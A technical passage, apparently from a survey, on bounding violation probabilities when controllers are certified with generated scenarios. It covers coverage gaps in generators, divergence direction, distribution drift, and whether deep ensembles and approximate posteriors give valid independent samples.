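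A cap on the density ratio is therefore the most useful thing to know, but often no cap exists. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, point out that much of the theory assumes a bounded ratio, although even two Gaussian distributions with the same spread and different means violate the assumption. Suppose a simulator draws wind speeds, in standardised units, from a Gaussian with mean 0, while wind speeds in service have the same spread but a mean of 1. The ratio at wind speed x is e^(x − 1/2), which grows without limit. The total variation distance is 0.38, which gives a bound of 38.4%, and the KL divergence is 0.5 nats, which gives a bound of 12.7%. Yet engineers who knew both distributions exactly could calculate that t is at most 1.8%, which is its value if the drone crashes in all winds above 3.09. Most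 of the 38.4% arises because the total variation distance reduces the whole difference between the distributions to one number.

Liu and colleagues avoid unbounded ratios by mixing a share α of the target into the sampling distribution, so that the ratio of the target to the mixture cannot exceed 1/α. This helps them estimate the ratio, but it doesn't reduce the number of real scenarios needed for certification. If a tenth of the 13,809 scenarios were real, the ratio would be at most 10 and the bound would be 1%. Those roughly 1,381 real scenarios would give the same bound without any simulation.

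Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) apply a similar transfer to a simulated drone swarm in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*. They assume a limit on how much the distribution of trajectories at deployment differs from the one at design time, measured by an f-divergence (a family of measures that includes total variation distance and KL divergence). They acknowledge that in practice people may not know this limit exactly, and would then set it according to how cautious they want to be. They also assume that anything that can happen in deployment has nonzero probability in the simulator, which rules out missing regions.

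### The direction of the KL divergence

The KL bound above uses KL(target, sampler), which averages over draws from the target. The reverse divergence, KL(sampler, target), averages over the sampler's draws, so a region the sampler never draws from contributes nothing to it directly.

If a sampler omits a region holding 5% of the target's probability and rescales the rest proportionally, every scenario it can produce is 1/0.95 times as likely as under the target. KL(sampler, target) is therefore ln(1/0.95), or only 0.051 nats. But in the missing region the density ratio of target to sampler is infinite, which makes KL(target, sampler) infinite too.

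An engineer who put 0.051 nats into the formula for the two coins would get a bound of 2.3%, although the drone may crash on 5.1% of flights. Exchanging p and t in the formula corrects the error, and the same 0.051 nats then gives a valid bound of about 5.5%. However, if KL(sampler, target) is κ, no number of draws can lower the corrected bound below 1 − e^(−κ), because the sampler may never visit a region with that target probability. For κ = 0.1, this limit is 9.5%.

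Many methods control the less useful direction of the KL divergence. Variational inference, a popular way of approximating a posterior, usually minimises KL(sampler, target), so the sampler can leave a large part of the target uncovered even when this value is low at the end of training.

### Mode collapse, missing support and thin tails

Missing coverage takes several forms, which affect the bound differently. In mode collapse, the generator concentrates on a few kinds of output but may still occasionally produce others. With missing support, it gives a region no probability. With thin tails, it produces extreme values, but their probability falls too fast as they become more extreme.

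*PacGAN* (2017) illustrates the difference between the first two with a pair of generators for a target that is uniform between 0 and 1. One generator is uniform between 0.2 and 1, so it never produces the lowest fifth of the range. The other covers the whole range but has density 0.6 on the lower half and 1.4 on the upper half. Both are at a total variation distance of 0.2 from the target, so p ≤ 0.1% gives a bound of 20.1% for either. But the ratio of the target's density to the generator's is at most 1/0.6 for the generator that covers the whole range, which lowers its bound to 0.17%.

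A Gaussian sampler has thinner tails than a Laplace target with the same mean and variance, because the Laplace tails fall only exponentially. The ratio of target to sampler density is therefore unbounded. KL(target, sampler) is still only 0.072 nats, since the target rarely reaches the values where the ratio is large.

| Coverage error | Largest density ratio | KL(target, sampler) | Bound for the target if p ≤ 0.1% |
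|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proportions, densities 0.6 and 1.4 | 1.67 | 0.087 nats | 0.17% |
| Missing lowest fifth | infinite | infinite | 20.1% |
| Gaussian in place of Laplace | infinite | 0.072 nats | 3.0% |

Severe mode collapse can be as dangerous as missing support if the test is short. Suppose it rains on 30% of real flights but in only 0.03% of generated scenarios, and the drone crashes in half of all rainy flights, real or generated. Its violation probability is 15% in service and 0.015% in the generator. A test of 13,809 draws will contain about four rainy scenarios, and the drone has a 13% chance of passing it. With 138,149 draws, that chance drops to about one in a billion. More simulation can therefore uncover failures that the generator makes too rare, but not those it leaves out.

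*PacGAN* measured how much real generators leave out. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator alongside a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated examples from real ones. Trained on 25 clusters of points arranged in a grid, an ordinary GAN reached an average of 17.3 of them in 2,500 samples. Yet 94.8% of its samples lay within three standard deviations of a cluster's centre, so nearly every sample looked realistic. The divergence from generated to real proportions averaged 0.70 nats, while the opposite divergence is infinite whenever a cluster receives no samples. Showing the discriminator several examples at once, which makes a lack of variety easier to detect, raised the average to between 23.8 and 24.8 clusters. These were small networks trained on artificial data, but this loss of variety, called mode collapse, also occurs in much larger generators,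 including language models.

### Why Gaussian noise gives thin tails

Mode collapse is a training fault that better training can fix, but thin tails can result from the generator's design. Many generators pass random noise, usually Gaussian, through a neural network. Two groups showed in July 2019 that such a generator cannot produce heavy tails if the network is Lipschitz, meaning that any change in the input changes the output by at most a constant L times as much. Networks made of linear layers and standard activation functions have this property.

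The proof by Wiese, Knobloch and Korn (2019), in *Copula & Marginal Flows*, takes only a few lines. Let g be the network and z₁, …, z_d its independent noise inputs. By the Lipschitz property,

|g(z)| ≤ |g(0)| + L(|z₁| + … + |z_d|).

The output can exceed a large value x only if at least one input exceeds (x − |g(0)|)/(dL) in size. The probability of that is at most d times the probability for a single input. The output's tail therefore falls at least as fast as the noise's tail, apart from a change of scale, so Gaussian noise cannot reproduce even the exponential tails of a Laplace distribution.

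In *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019) proved the version that later work usually cites. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the average of e^(λX) is infinite for every λ > 0, and show that a Lipschitz map of light-tailed noise is always light-tailed. They also trained Real-NVP, a network that transforms noise through invertible steps, on heavy-tailed data. On their index of tail heaviness, the data scored 0.81, but the noise and the trained model's output both scored 0.15. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) calls this limit the "Lipschitz barrier" and applies it to standard models of the same type.

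For example, a generator with one Gaussian input, L = 3 and g(0) = 0 produces a value beyond ±30 with probability at most 1.5 in 10^23, because the noise would have to exceed ten standard deviations. Under a Cauchy distribution, which has heavy tails, such values have a probability of 2.1%. The generator can in principle produce some of them, but no feasible test would contain one, so for the violation bound the missing share m is effectively 2.1%.

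Generators with bounded noise are even worse, because a Lipschitz network turns bounded noise into bounded output. *Pareto GAN* (2021) reports that when a GAN with uniform noise was trained on a mixture of two Cauchy distributions, every sample fell between −15 and 15, so the tails were missing entirely.

*On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (Tam and Dunson, 2025) extends the result to diffusion models, which turn noise into an output through many small denoising steps. Each step is Lipschitz, so the whole sequence is too, with a constant equal to the product of the steps' constants. Tam and Dunson trained GANs and a diffusion model on 10,000 points from a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution. The generated samples matched the centre of the data well but contained no outliers. A GAN trained on 4,096 daily returns of two American stock indices, from 2008 to 2024, reproduced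 the correlation between the indices but produced too few large movements.

Tam and Dunson stress that neither more data nor a larger network removes the limit, which is true of the tail's ultimate shape. But a larger network can have a larger L, and since the theorem allows L to be arbitrarily large, the generator may closely match the target out to any given distance. Many physical quantities have a maximum, so engineers mainly need to know whether the generator is accurate up to that maximum.

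The known remedies either replace the noise with noise whose tail heaviness is adjusted in training, as Jaini and colleagues do, or let the user specify the tail exactly, as Wiese and colleagues do. Wiese and colleagues explain that a model has to extrapolate in the tail because few observations lie there. The probability of a once-in-a-century gust then depends on the assumed shape of the tail, and so does any violation bound that relies on such gusts.

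### What the generator's own samples cannot reveal

Engineers who have only the generator cannot estimate m, however many samples they draw. The target might equal the sampling distribution, or it might be a mixture of 95% that distribution and 5% freezing rain, which the generator never produces. The generator's samples have the same distribution in both cases, so any statistic computed from them does too. A method that reliably reported at least 5% in the second case would report at least 5% just as often in the first, where nothing is missing. The same argument works for a missing share of 50% or 99%, so the only upper limit on m that is reliable in every case is 100%.

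Statisticians reach the same conclusion about data in general. Cai, Jiang and Li (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization*, observe that samples provide no useful information about a target that may differ arbitrarily from their source. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) likewise calls it impossible to bound the error under such a change without assumptions.

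The samples can sometimes reveal a lack of variety. *PacGAN* tested for near-duplicates in batches of 1,024 generated faces. For an ordinary GAN, between 42% and 100% of batches contained a pair that human reviewers judged to be duplicates, depending on the size of the discriminator. Frequent duplicates suggest mode collapse if the real population is diverse. Their absence is much weaker evidence of good coverage, because a generator that never produces freezing rain can still produce many different dry days.

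Knowing m also doesn't tell the engineers how the controller behaves in the missing region. Adil and Błasiok note that if two distributions have no outcomes in common, samples from one cannot be used to estimate a function's average value under the other, even if both distributions are known exactly. The engineers would have to build freezing-rain scenarios some other way and test the drone in those.

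If the generator does give every region some probability, engineers can correct the proportions by weighting each scenario by its density ratio. They rarely know this ratio, so they have to learn it from data. Enabe and Provasi separate the resulting error into random variation, which shrinks as the number of draws grows, and a bias from errors in the learned ratio, which doesn't. For example, suppose ice occurs in 0.1% of generated scenarios and 1% of real ones, and the drone always crashes when there is ice and never otherwise. The correct weight for ice is 10. If the learned weight is 4, the estimated violation probability approaches 0.4% instead of 1% as engineers draw more scenarios. If the sample contains no violation, the weighted estimate is zero whatever the weights are, so a bound on the violation probability still requires a limit on how large the weights can be.

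### When the target moves after sampling

A sampling distribution that was accurate on the day of the test may become inaccurate as the climate changes, parts wear out and other road users adapt. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) describes a calibrated rule that lets a robot abstain from risky actions, with a violation bound of 5%. On a subset of the objects, the median violation rate was 3.8%. As a noise level increased beyond the calibration range, the rate rose to 5.4% at 0.21, 8.7% at 0.25 and 11.2% at 0.30. The recommended precaution is to calibrate over a slightly wider range than expected in use.

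Total variation distance and KL divergence can exaggerate small drifts. Suppose a simulator draws wind speeds from a list of records, and next year every wind is 0.01 metres per second stronger. If none of the new values is on the old list, the total variation distance is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, although the change would hardly affect the drone. The Wasserstein distance is more suitable here because it measures the smallest average distance that outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other, which in this case is 0.01 metres per second.

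Shukla, Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Chance Constrained Optimization in Dynamic Environment*, use this distance to bound the effect of drift. The engineers test the controller in each sampled scenario and in every scenario within a distance r of it, and count a violation if it fails in any of them. Let ρ be the Wasserstein distance between the old distribution and the new one. One can then pair each old scenario with a new one so that the average distance within a pair is ρ. By Markov's inequality, at most a share ρ/r of the pairs are more than r apart. In all the other pairs, a controller that passes the enlarged test on the old scenario also passes on the new one. Hence

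t ≤ p + ρ/r,

where p is the probability of failing the enlarged test. Shukla and colleagues go on to derive a theorem about the number of scenarios, but the limit it gives on a probability, as printed, exceeds 1 for any realistic number of them, so the inequality for a single scenario is the useful part.

For example, if the engineers check every wind within 5 metres per second of each sampled one, and the winds drift by 0.1 metres per second on average, the drift adds 2 percentage points and a bound of 0.1% becomes 2.1%. To limit the increase to 0.1 percentage points, they would have to check all winds within 100 metres per second, and no drone would survive the strongest of those. The inequality is therefore useful only when the drift is very small compared with the controller's safety margin.

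Shukla and colleagues also let the distance between the two distributions depend on the time between them, which in effect limits how long a certificate stays valid. If the winds drift by at most 0.02 metres per second each month, the bound grows by at most 0.4 percentage points a month, from 0.1% on the day of the test to 4.9% a year later. A sudden change, such as a new flight route, can shift the distribution by the same distance in a day.

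## Deep ensembles as a source of samples

The simplest way to obtain many world models is to train the same neural network on the same data many times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. M training runs produce a deep ensemble with M members. Each member predicts the next state from the present state and an action, so it can serve as a world model. Repeatedly using a member's prediction as its next input state, with random noise if the model includes it, produces a simulated trajectory, or rollout.

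### The law of training over seeds

When the data and training recipe are fixed, the random seed determines the trained network. Ensemble members trained with independent seeds are therefore independent draws from the same distribution of networks, even if they closely resemble one another, so the zero-violation formula applies to them. If the verifier can evaluate the controller in each of M networks and finds no violation, the violation bound limits the probability that another network trained the same way would show one.

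| Networks without a violation | Violation bound at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 29 | 21% |
| 100 | 6.7% |
| 688 | 1% |

Some common habits break the networks' independence. If engineers train twenty networks and keep the best five, for example, whether one network stays depends on how the others turned out. They can still reject failed training runs by a rule they set beforehand, since the rule is then part of the recipe. A team that trained its controller inside the ensemble also needs new networks, trained from new seeds, for the test, just as it would need new scenarios of any other kind.

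Ensembles built for prediction are usually far too small to give a tight bound. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) trained ensembles of 100 networks to forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, in climate simulations. The forecasts stopped improving beyond about 10 to 20 networks, so a forecaster has little reason to train more. But if none of 20 networks produces a violation, the upper bound on the probability of a violation is still 29%.

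### Five networks with 200 rollouts each

Rollouts take much less compute than training runs, so engineers may hope to make up for a small ensemble with many rollouts. Suppose they train five networks, simulate 200 noisy drone flights in each, and see no crash. If they treat the 1,000 rollouts as independent draws of a world model, the formula gives a violation bound of 0.7% at β = 0.001.

That figure is correct for the five networks they have. Let Q₁, …, Q₅ be the crash probabilities in these networks and Q̄ the average. The chance of seeing no crash is

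(1 − Q₁)^200 × … × (1 − Q₅)^200 ≤ (1 − Q̄)^1,000,

because a product of numbers with a given average is largest when they are all equal. The engineers can therefore conclude that a new rollout, in one of these five networks picked at random, has at most a 0.7% chance of a crash.

The five networks support a bound no tighter than 75% on the crash probability of a rollout in a newly trained network. As with the simulators trained on flight records, all five may happen to be of a harmless kind, and more rollouts in them would not reveal this. If the crash probability were the same in every network, the 0.7% bound would also apply to a new network, but five networks are too few to establish whether it is the same.

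The engineers can get a tighter bound from 1,000 rollouts by spreading them over more networks. Ten rollouts in each of 100 networks give a bound of 6.7%, and one rollout in each of 1,000 networks gives 0.7%. Extra rollouts within a network are useful mainly for estimating its crash probability when the verifier cannot compute it.

### Whether the law of training is a posterior

The law of training describes the randomness of an optimiser, while a posterior describes uncertainty about the world, and the two can differ completely. Suppose a model has one unknown number, the probability that a car skids on a certain road, and the data are ten test drives without a skid. The best-fitting value is zero, and training reaches it from every seed, so every member predicts that the car never skids. Under a uniform prior, however, the posterior predictive probability of a skid on the next drive is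 1/12, or 8.3%, and the posterior probability that the car skids on more than a tenth of drives is 31%. Training 688 members would give a valid 1% bound for the law of training, but it would not show that the road is safe.

Neural networks have many good solutions, so the members of a deep ensemble differ. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that this makes ensembles a good way to do Bayesian model averaging, which means averaging the predictions of all networks, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Ordinary training replaces the whole posterior with a single network. Many Bayesian approximations describe the posterior around one solution, where networks tend to make similar predictions. Independent training runs reach separate regions of good solutions, called basins, where the predictions differ more, so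 each new member adds more to the average.

Wilson and Izmailov tested this on a small regression problem. As a reference, they combined 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain method for sampling network weights. The average prediction of 50 independently trained networks was closer to the reference than the prediction of a variational approximation, which was overconfident between clusters of data. Adding networks quickly brought the ensemble closer to the reference, while drawing more samples from the variational approximation hardly changed its distance.

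However, their argument is about the average prediction. They write that "we do not need samples from a posterior" to predict accurately, and recommend choosing networks that add something new. A violation bound also requires networks to appear in proportion to their posterior probability. Suppose two basins each hold half of the posterior probability, but 95% of seeds lead to the first, and the drone crashes in every network from the second and in none from the first. The violation probability is then 5% under the law of training, against 50% under the posterior. Weighting the basins correctly would correct the average prediction, but counting the ensemble members in which the drone crashes would still give the wrong violation probability.

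D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021) argue in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* that ordinary ensembles do not sample from the posterior. In ordinary training with a prior on the weights, each member moves towards a local peak of the posterior density and stops there. Even with infinitely many members, nothing makes them spread out around the peaks or reach the peaks in the right proportions. Sampling methods add random noise of a particular size, called Langevin noise, at every step, and D'Angelo and Fortuin regard this noise as crucial for reaching the true posterior.

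Their own remedy is repulsion. Each member still moves uphill, but a second term pushes it away from members with similar weights or similar predictions. If the members have density q and the posterior has density π, the ideal step for a member with weights w follows the gradient of

log π(w) − log q(w).

A member in a crowded region, where q is high compared with π, therefore moves out of it. The movement stops when q matches π. In practice the method estimates q from the members, and the estimate becomes exact only as their number goes to infinity. In a one-dimensional regression problem, the versions that compare predictions came closer to the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference than ordinary ensembles did. D'Angelo and Fortuin found that ordinary ensembles failed to represent the uncertainty between data points, where Wilson and Izmailov had found them adequate. The quality of the approximation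 therefore seems to vary even among toy problems.

Members of a repulsive ensemble are not independent draws, because they train together and each member's updates depend on the others. This matters little for prediction, but the formula for the violation bound requires independence. To use it, the engineers would have to train many repulsive ensembles separately and take one member from each.

### An exact result for very wide networks

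*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) considers infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error. For these networks, the distribution of trained outputs over random initializations has an exact formula. Before training, the outputs follow a Gaussian process, so the outputs at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, with covariance K. Training changes the outputs according to the neural tangent kernel Θ, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. The trained outputs also follow a Gaussian process, but it is a posterior only if K and Θ are proportional, which they are not for ordinary networks.

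A case with one training input X, one observed value Y and one test input x shows the mismatch. Let K be 1 at each input and 0.8 between them, and let Θ be 2 at each input and 1 between them. If f₀ is the network's initial function, its prediction at x after training is

f₀(x) − ½ (f₀(X) − Y).

Over seeds, this has mean Y/2 and variance 1 + 0.25 − 0.8 = 0.45. Training does not sample from the posterior under a prior with covariance Θ or one with covariance K. The prior with covariance Θ would give the same mean but a variance of 1.5. The prior with covariance K, which describes the untrained networks, would give a mean of 0.8Y and a variance of 0.36.

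He et al. fix this by giving each member an extra random function that training cannot change. Its covariance is Θ − K, which supplies the missing variance. Each trained member is then an exact draw from the posterior with prior covariance Θ. In the example, the extra function adds 1 + 0.25 − 0.2 = 1.05 to the variance at x, bringing the total to 1.5. If a prediction more than 3 above Y/2 counts as a violation, the correction raises the ensemble's probability of a violation from about 4 in a million to 0.7%.

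Unlike repulsion, this correction leaves the members independent, so for infinitely wide networks engineers could apply the binomial formula to draws from a true posterior. Real networks have finite width, so they match the theory only approximately. The prior is also a by-product of the architecture, so engineers might not accept it as a description of what they believed about the drone's environment before seeing the data.

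### A prior learned from the data

In *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) reach the opposite conclusion from D'Angelo and Fortuin by letting the prior depend on the data. Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the data instead of fixing it in advance.

Their Observation 1 concerns a prior that puts all its probability on networks under which the data have the same likelihood c. Bayes' rule multiplies each network's prior probability by c and then divides by the total, which is also c, so the posterior equals the prior.

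Their Proposition 1 identifies the best prior when any distribution over networks is allowable. Let π be the prior and q an approximate posterior, and choose both to maximise the standard objective of variational inference,

(average log-likelihood of the data under q) − KL(q, π).

Setting π equal to q makes the KL term zero, its smallest possible value. The remaining term, the average log-likelihood, is largest when q gives all its probability to networks of maximum likelihood. The optimal pairs are therefore exactly those in which π equals q and q gives probability only to such networks. If every training run reaches maximum likelihood, one optimal choice is to let both π and q be the ensemble, with probability 1/M on each of its M members. By Observation 1, this distribution is also its own exact posterior, so averaging over the members is exact Bayesian averaging.

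The result is correct, but it gives little assurance about unseen cases. In the skidding example, only a skid probability of zero has maximum likelihood, so after ten drives the learned prior and the posterior both put all their probability on the car never skidding. A single maximum-likelihood network also satisfies the proposition, so an ensemble of one is as exactly Bayesian as an ensemble of a thousand. Engineers who took the five-member posterior as their target could check all five networks and, without sampling, report a violation probability of exactly zero.

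Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that such priors may be too strong, because they make Bayesian inference trivial. They also point out that the proposition gives no way to choose among the many optimal priors, which may disagree about every situation outside the data. They see no contradiction with work arguing that ensembles are not Bayesian, since that work fixes the prior beforehand. A fixed prior is more useful for a safety claim, because it can keep some probability on worlds that the data have not ruled out.

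Good average predictions on familiar data are weak evidence that an ensemble is a suitable source of scenarios, because a safety test depends heavily on unfamiliar situations. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary ensembles with ensembles of approximate Bayesian neural networks. Once the ensembles were large enough, the ordinary ones consistently did better on data like the training data, while the Bayesian ones did better on unfamiliar data.

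### Disagreement and shared error

Ensemble members can be independent draws and still err in the same situations. Suppose 10% of situations are hard, and each trained network has an even chance of getting each hard situation wrong but gets all the others right. Each network then errs in 5% of situations. Any two networks both err in 2.5% of situations, ten times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent across situations. Their errors overlap this much because the training data make the same situations hard for every network, even though each network's seed independently determines whether it fails in a given one.

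Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, call the assumption of independent errors unrealistic. They measure how often each pair of members errs together (the tandem loss) on data kept out of training, and choose the members' voting weights partly to reduce it. This can improve a prediction, but a weighted vote is no longer a sample from the distribution that training produces. They also doubt that posterior samples make good ensembles, because a posterior narrows as data accumulate and its samples become alike. Diversity among members helps prediction, but a violation bound requires samples whose diversity matches that of the target distribution.

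Engineers often use disagreement among members as a warning that the ensemble is unreliable. In the El Niño study, McAfee and Barnes trained one ensemble on simulated climate up to 1949, another up to 2024 and a third up to 2098, and tested all three on separate simulations of the whole period. As climate change moved conditions away from the training data, disagreement rose along with the errors. The individual networks' own uncertainty estimates tracked the errors less reliably. But disagreement is not guaranteed to rise in unfamiliar conditions. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that replace engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong.

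Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, separate the part of the error that disagreement reveals from the part that it misses. They use log loss, which is high when a model gives the actual next piece of text a low probability. Let E be the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. Then

average member's loss − E = spread + (loss of the pooled prediction − E).

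The spread is how much pooling the members' predictions reduces the loss, and it is zero if the members all agree. The last term is the error that remains after pooling, including all the mistakes the members share. Disagreement among the members gives no information about this error, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call invisible.

They measured the spread in 72 comparisons of public language models and in 35 settings of small models they trained themselves. Larger models disagreed less in every family. The spread fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent between about 0.08 and 0.20, so models with ten times as many parameters had 17% to 37% less spread. The invisible error fell faster. In the Delphi family, whose members differ only in their seeds, a tenfold increase in size cuts the fitted spread by 37% and the invisible error by 53%. If the spread and the invisible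 error were equal at first, this increase would raise the visible share of the error from 50% to 57%.

Disagreement between larger models therefore reveals a greater share of their error, and that error is smaller. This is more encouraging than the shrinking disagreement alone would suggest, although the estimate of the error that disagreement doesn't reveal depends on E, which nobody knows exactly. The average loss on text also doesn't determine the probability of a violation, because a shared mistake about a rare and dangerous situation adds almost nothing to the average but may account for every crash.

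### Cheap ensembles

Because full training runs are expensive, many methods let the members share part of the work. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models to a branching point and then continued from it several times with the data in different orders. If b/T is the fraction of training that the members share, they lose about

0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

of the spread that fully separate runs would have. Sharing the first half of training removes about 63% of it, and sharing the first 90% removes about 82%. They also tried LoRA, which leaves the trained network unchanged and adds small trainable corrections to its weights. When they branched late in training, LoRA pairs had two to four times less spread than pairs that continued to train all their weights. A training penalty for agreement increased the spread, but mainly by making the individual members worse.

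*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports an even greater loss of diversity. BatchEnsemble members share their main weights and differ only in the scaling factors in each layer. When four members were trained to recognise handwritten digits, their predictions almost never differed, even on shifted or unfamiliar images, whereas four separately trained networks disagreed substantially.

Different starting weights seem to make an ensemble's members differ more than different training data does. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025), networks ended in the same basin when they started from the same weights and in different basins when they did not, whether or not they trained on the same part of the data. For two common kinds of image classifier, networks from the same basin repeated each other's mistakes more consistently than networks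 from different basins, though the effect was weaker in simpler networks.

Branched members are still conditionally independent if each continuation has its own random seed, but the condition now includes the shared part of training. A violation bound therefore covers further continuations from the same branching point, but not a new training run. A hundred branches from one half-trained network count as only one sample from the distribution of complete training runs.

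### Huge weather ensembles

In weather forecasting, scenarios can far outnumber the networks that produce them. In *Huge Ensembles Part I*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) trained 34 networks of 1.1 billion parameters each on a reconstruction of past global weather, training each from scratch partly to avoid choosing a branching point. In *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024), they ran 29 of these networks from 256 slightly different starting states each, producing 7,424 forecasts for every day of summer 2023.

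Suppose that none of the 7,424 forecasts for some day contains a heatwave severe enough to overload a power grid. If the forecasts were independent, the upper bound on the probability of such a heatwave in a new forecast would be 0.09% at β = 0.001. But they come from only 29 networks, so the bound for a forecast from a newly trained network is 21%. The 256 starting states used with each network are not independent either, because they come in 128 pairs, with the same disturbance added to one and subtracted from the other.

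The forecasters chose this design to save computing time. Training one network took 16 hours on 256 graphics processors, or 4,096 processor-hours. Producing all the summer's forecasts took 18,432 processor-hours, as much as training four and a half networks. To reach a bound of 1%, the forecasters would need 688 networks, which would take about 2.8 million processor-hours to train.

Mahesh and colleagues chose 29 networks by drawing repeated samples from the 34 and measuring the spread of their five-day forecasts. The spread levelled off at about 29 networks, and they concluded that this number adequately samples all the networks they could have trained. That is reasonable for the typical variation between networks, but spread is a poor measure of rare behaviour. A fault that occurs in 5% of training runs would be absent from all 29 networks 23% of the time, and resampling the same 34 networks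 cannot reveal a fault that none of them has.

The number of networks also affects the precision of an estimated probability. For one hot day in Shreveport, Louisiana, 1,340 of the 7,424 forecasts (18%) exceeded a threshold for extreme temperature. Mahesh and colleagues resampled the individual forecasts and obtained a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 18.9%. They present this as the uncertainty from having finitely many forecasts, which is fair for these 29 networks. An interval that also accounted for the choice of networks would be wider. If exceeding the threshold had a correlation of only 0.05 between forecasts from the same network, the variance of the estimate would be 13.75 times as large (the design effect), and the interval would run from about 15% to 21%.

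At ten days ahead, the typical spread of the forecasts roughly matched their typical error against the actual weather, as it should if the actual weather behaves like one more forecast. The ensemble did less well at the extremes. If the real temperature were one more independent draw from the same distribution as the 7,424 forecasts, it would exceed all of them about once in 7,425 cases, or 0.013% of the time, and perhaps twice as often among warmer-than-average cases. In 0.32% of the warmer-than-average cases in summer 2023, the huge ensemble missed a temperature that a conventional ensemble of 50 physics-based forecasts captured. Its total share of misses was therefore at least ten times what independent draws would give. Mahesh and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's average forecast may have been biased in these cases. Training more networks would help if the 29 happened to be unrepresentative,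 but a bias from their shared training data or architecture would recur with every new seed.

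## Variational and other approximate posteriors

A deep ensemble needs a complete training run for every independent draw. With an approximate posterior, engineers train once to obtain a probability distribution q over a network's weights, then draw as many networks from q as they like. A network with such a distribution over its weights is a Bayesian neural network. Each draw is a complete world model, so the 13,809 draws for a 0.1% bound require simulated flights but no further training.

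Most of these methods give independent draws once q is fixed, so the violation bound holds for q, though not necessarily for the posterior.

### How each method draws a network

Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior with a distribution q that gives each weight its own independent Gaussian. Training adjusts the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each weight to bring q as close as possible to the posterior in KL divergence. Drawing a network means sampling a separate ε from a standard Gaussian for each weight and setting the weight to μ + σε. Successive networks are independent draws from q.

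Treating the weights as independent can make q far too narrow. Suppose the posterior for two weights is Gaussian, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. The closest mean-field distribution has the right means, but its variances are only 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. If the drone crashes whenever the first weight is more than 2 above its mean, the violation probability is 2.3% under the posterior and less than one in ten billion under q. Such correlations are common even in simple models. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar et al., 2026) gives the example of fitting a straight line to data far from the origin, which makes the slope and intercept correlated.

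Monte Carlo dropout switches off hidden units at random during training and continues to do so afterwards. Each random pattern of active units gives a different network, and the networks are independent because the patterns are. To sample a world model, engineers must keep one pattern for a whole rollout. Drawing a new pattern at every step would change the world model mid-rollout, and errors that build up within one model could cancel out. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) recounts earlier work which found that duplicating the data leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, whereas a posterior would normally narrow.

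The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network at a peak of the posterior. It measures how sharply the log posterior curves there and approximates the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same peak and curvature. The Gaussian's covariance is the inverse of the curvature matrix, and its draws are independent. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) notes that computing this inverse is usually intractable for large networks, so practitioners simplify the matrix.

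The shape of the posterior away from its peak has no influence on this Gaussian. Suppose a car skids in one of ten test drives, and the prior for its skid probability is uniform. The posterior peaks at 10%, and there is an 11.3% chance that the skid probability exceeds 30%. The Laplace approximation puts that chance at 1.8% and places 15% of its probability on negative values, which are impossible. Applying the approximation to the log-odds of a skid removes the negative values but changes the 1.8% to 16%, whereas the exact answer is the same on either scale.

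SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to the weights that a network passes through during training. The simple version that *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) describes averages each weight and its square, computes a mean and variance from these averages, and draws networks from the resulting Gaussian. These draws are independent, although the recorded weights were not. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019), which introduced SWAG, justifies the Gaussian by observing that the posterior looks close to Gaussian in the directions that training explores. But a higher learning rate makes the weights vary more during training, which widens the fitted Gaussian even though the posterior stays the same.

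*Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo* (2025) describes Laplace and SWAG as fast and successful in practice but lacking formal guarantees of consistency, so more computation will not necessarily bring them closer to the posterior. In mean-field inference, more computation can at best find the closest distribution to the posterior that treats the weights as independent.

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) produces a Markov chain of networks. At each step, it estimates the slope of the log posterior from a small batch of data, moves the weights uphill by half the step size times that slope, and adds Gaussian noise with a variance equal to the step size. Each network differs only slightly from the last, so consecutive draws are strongly dependent. The chain also settles into a distribution other than the posterior, because the steps have finite size and the batches add noise.

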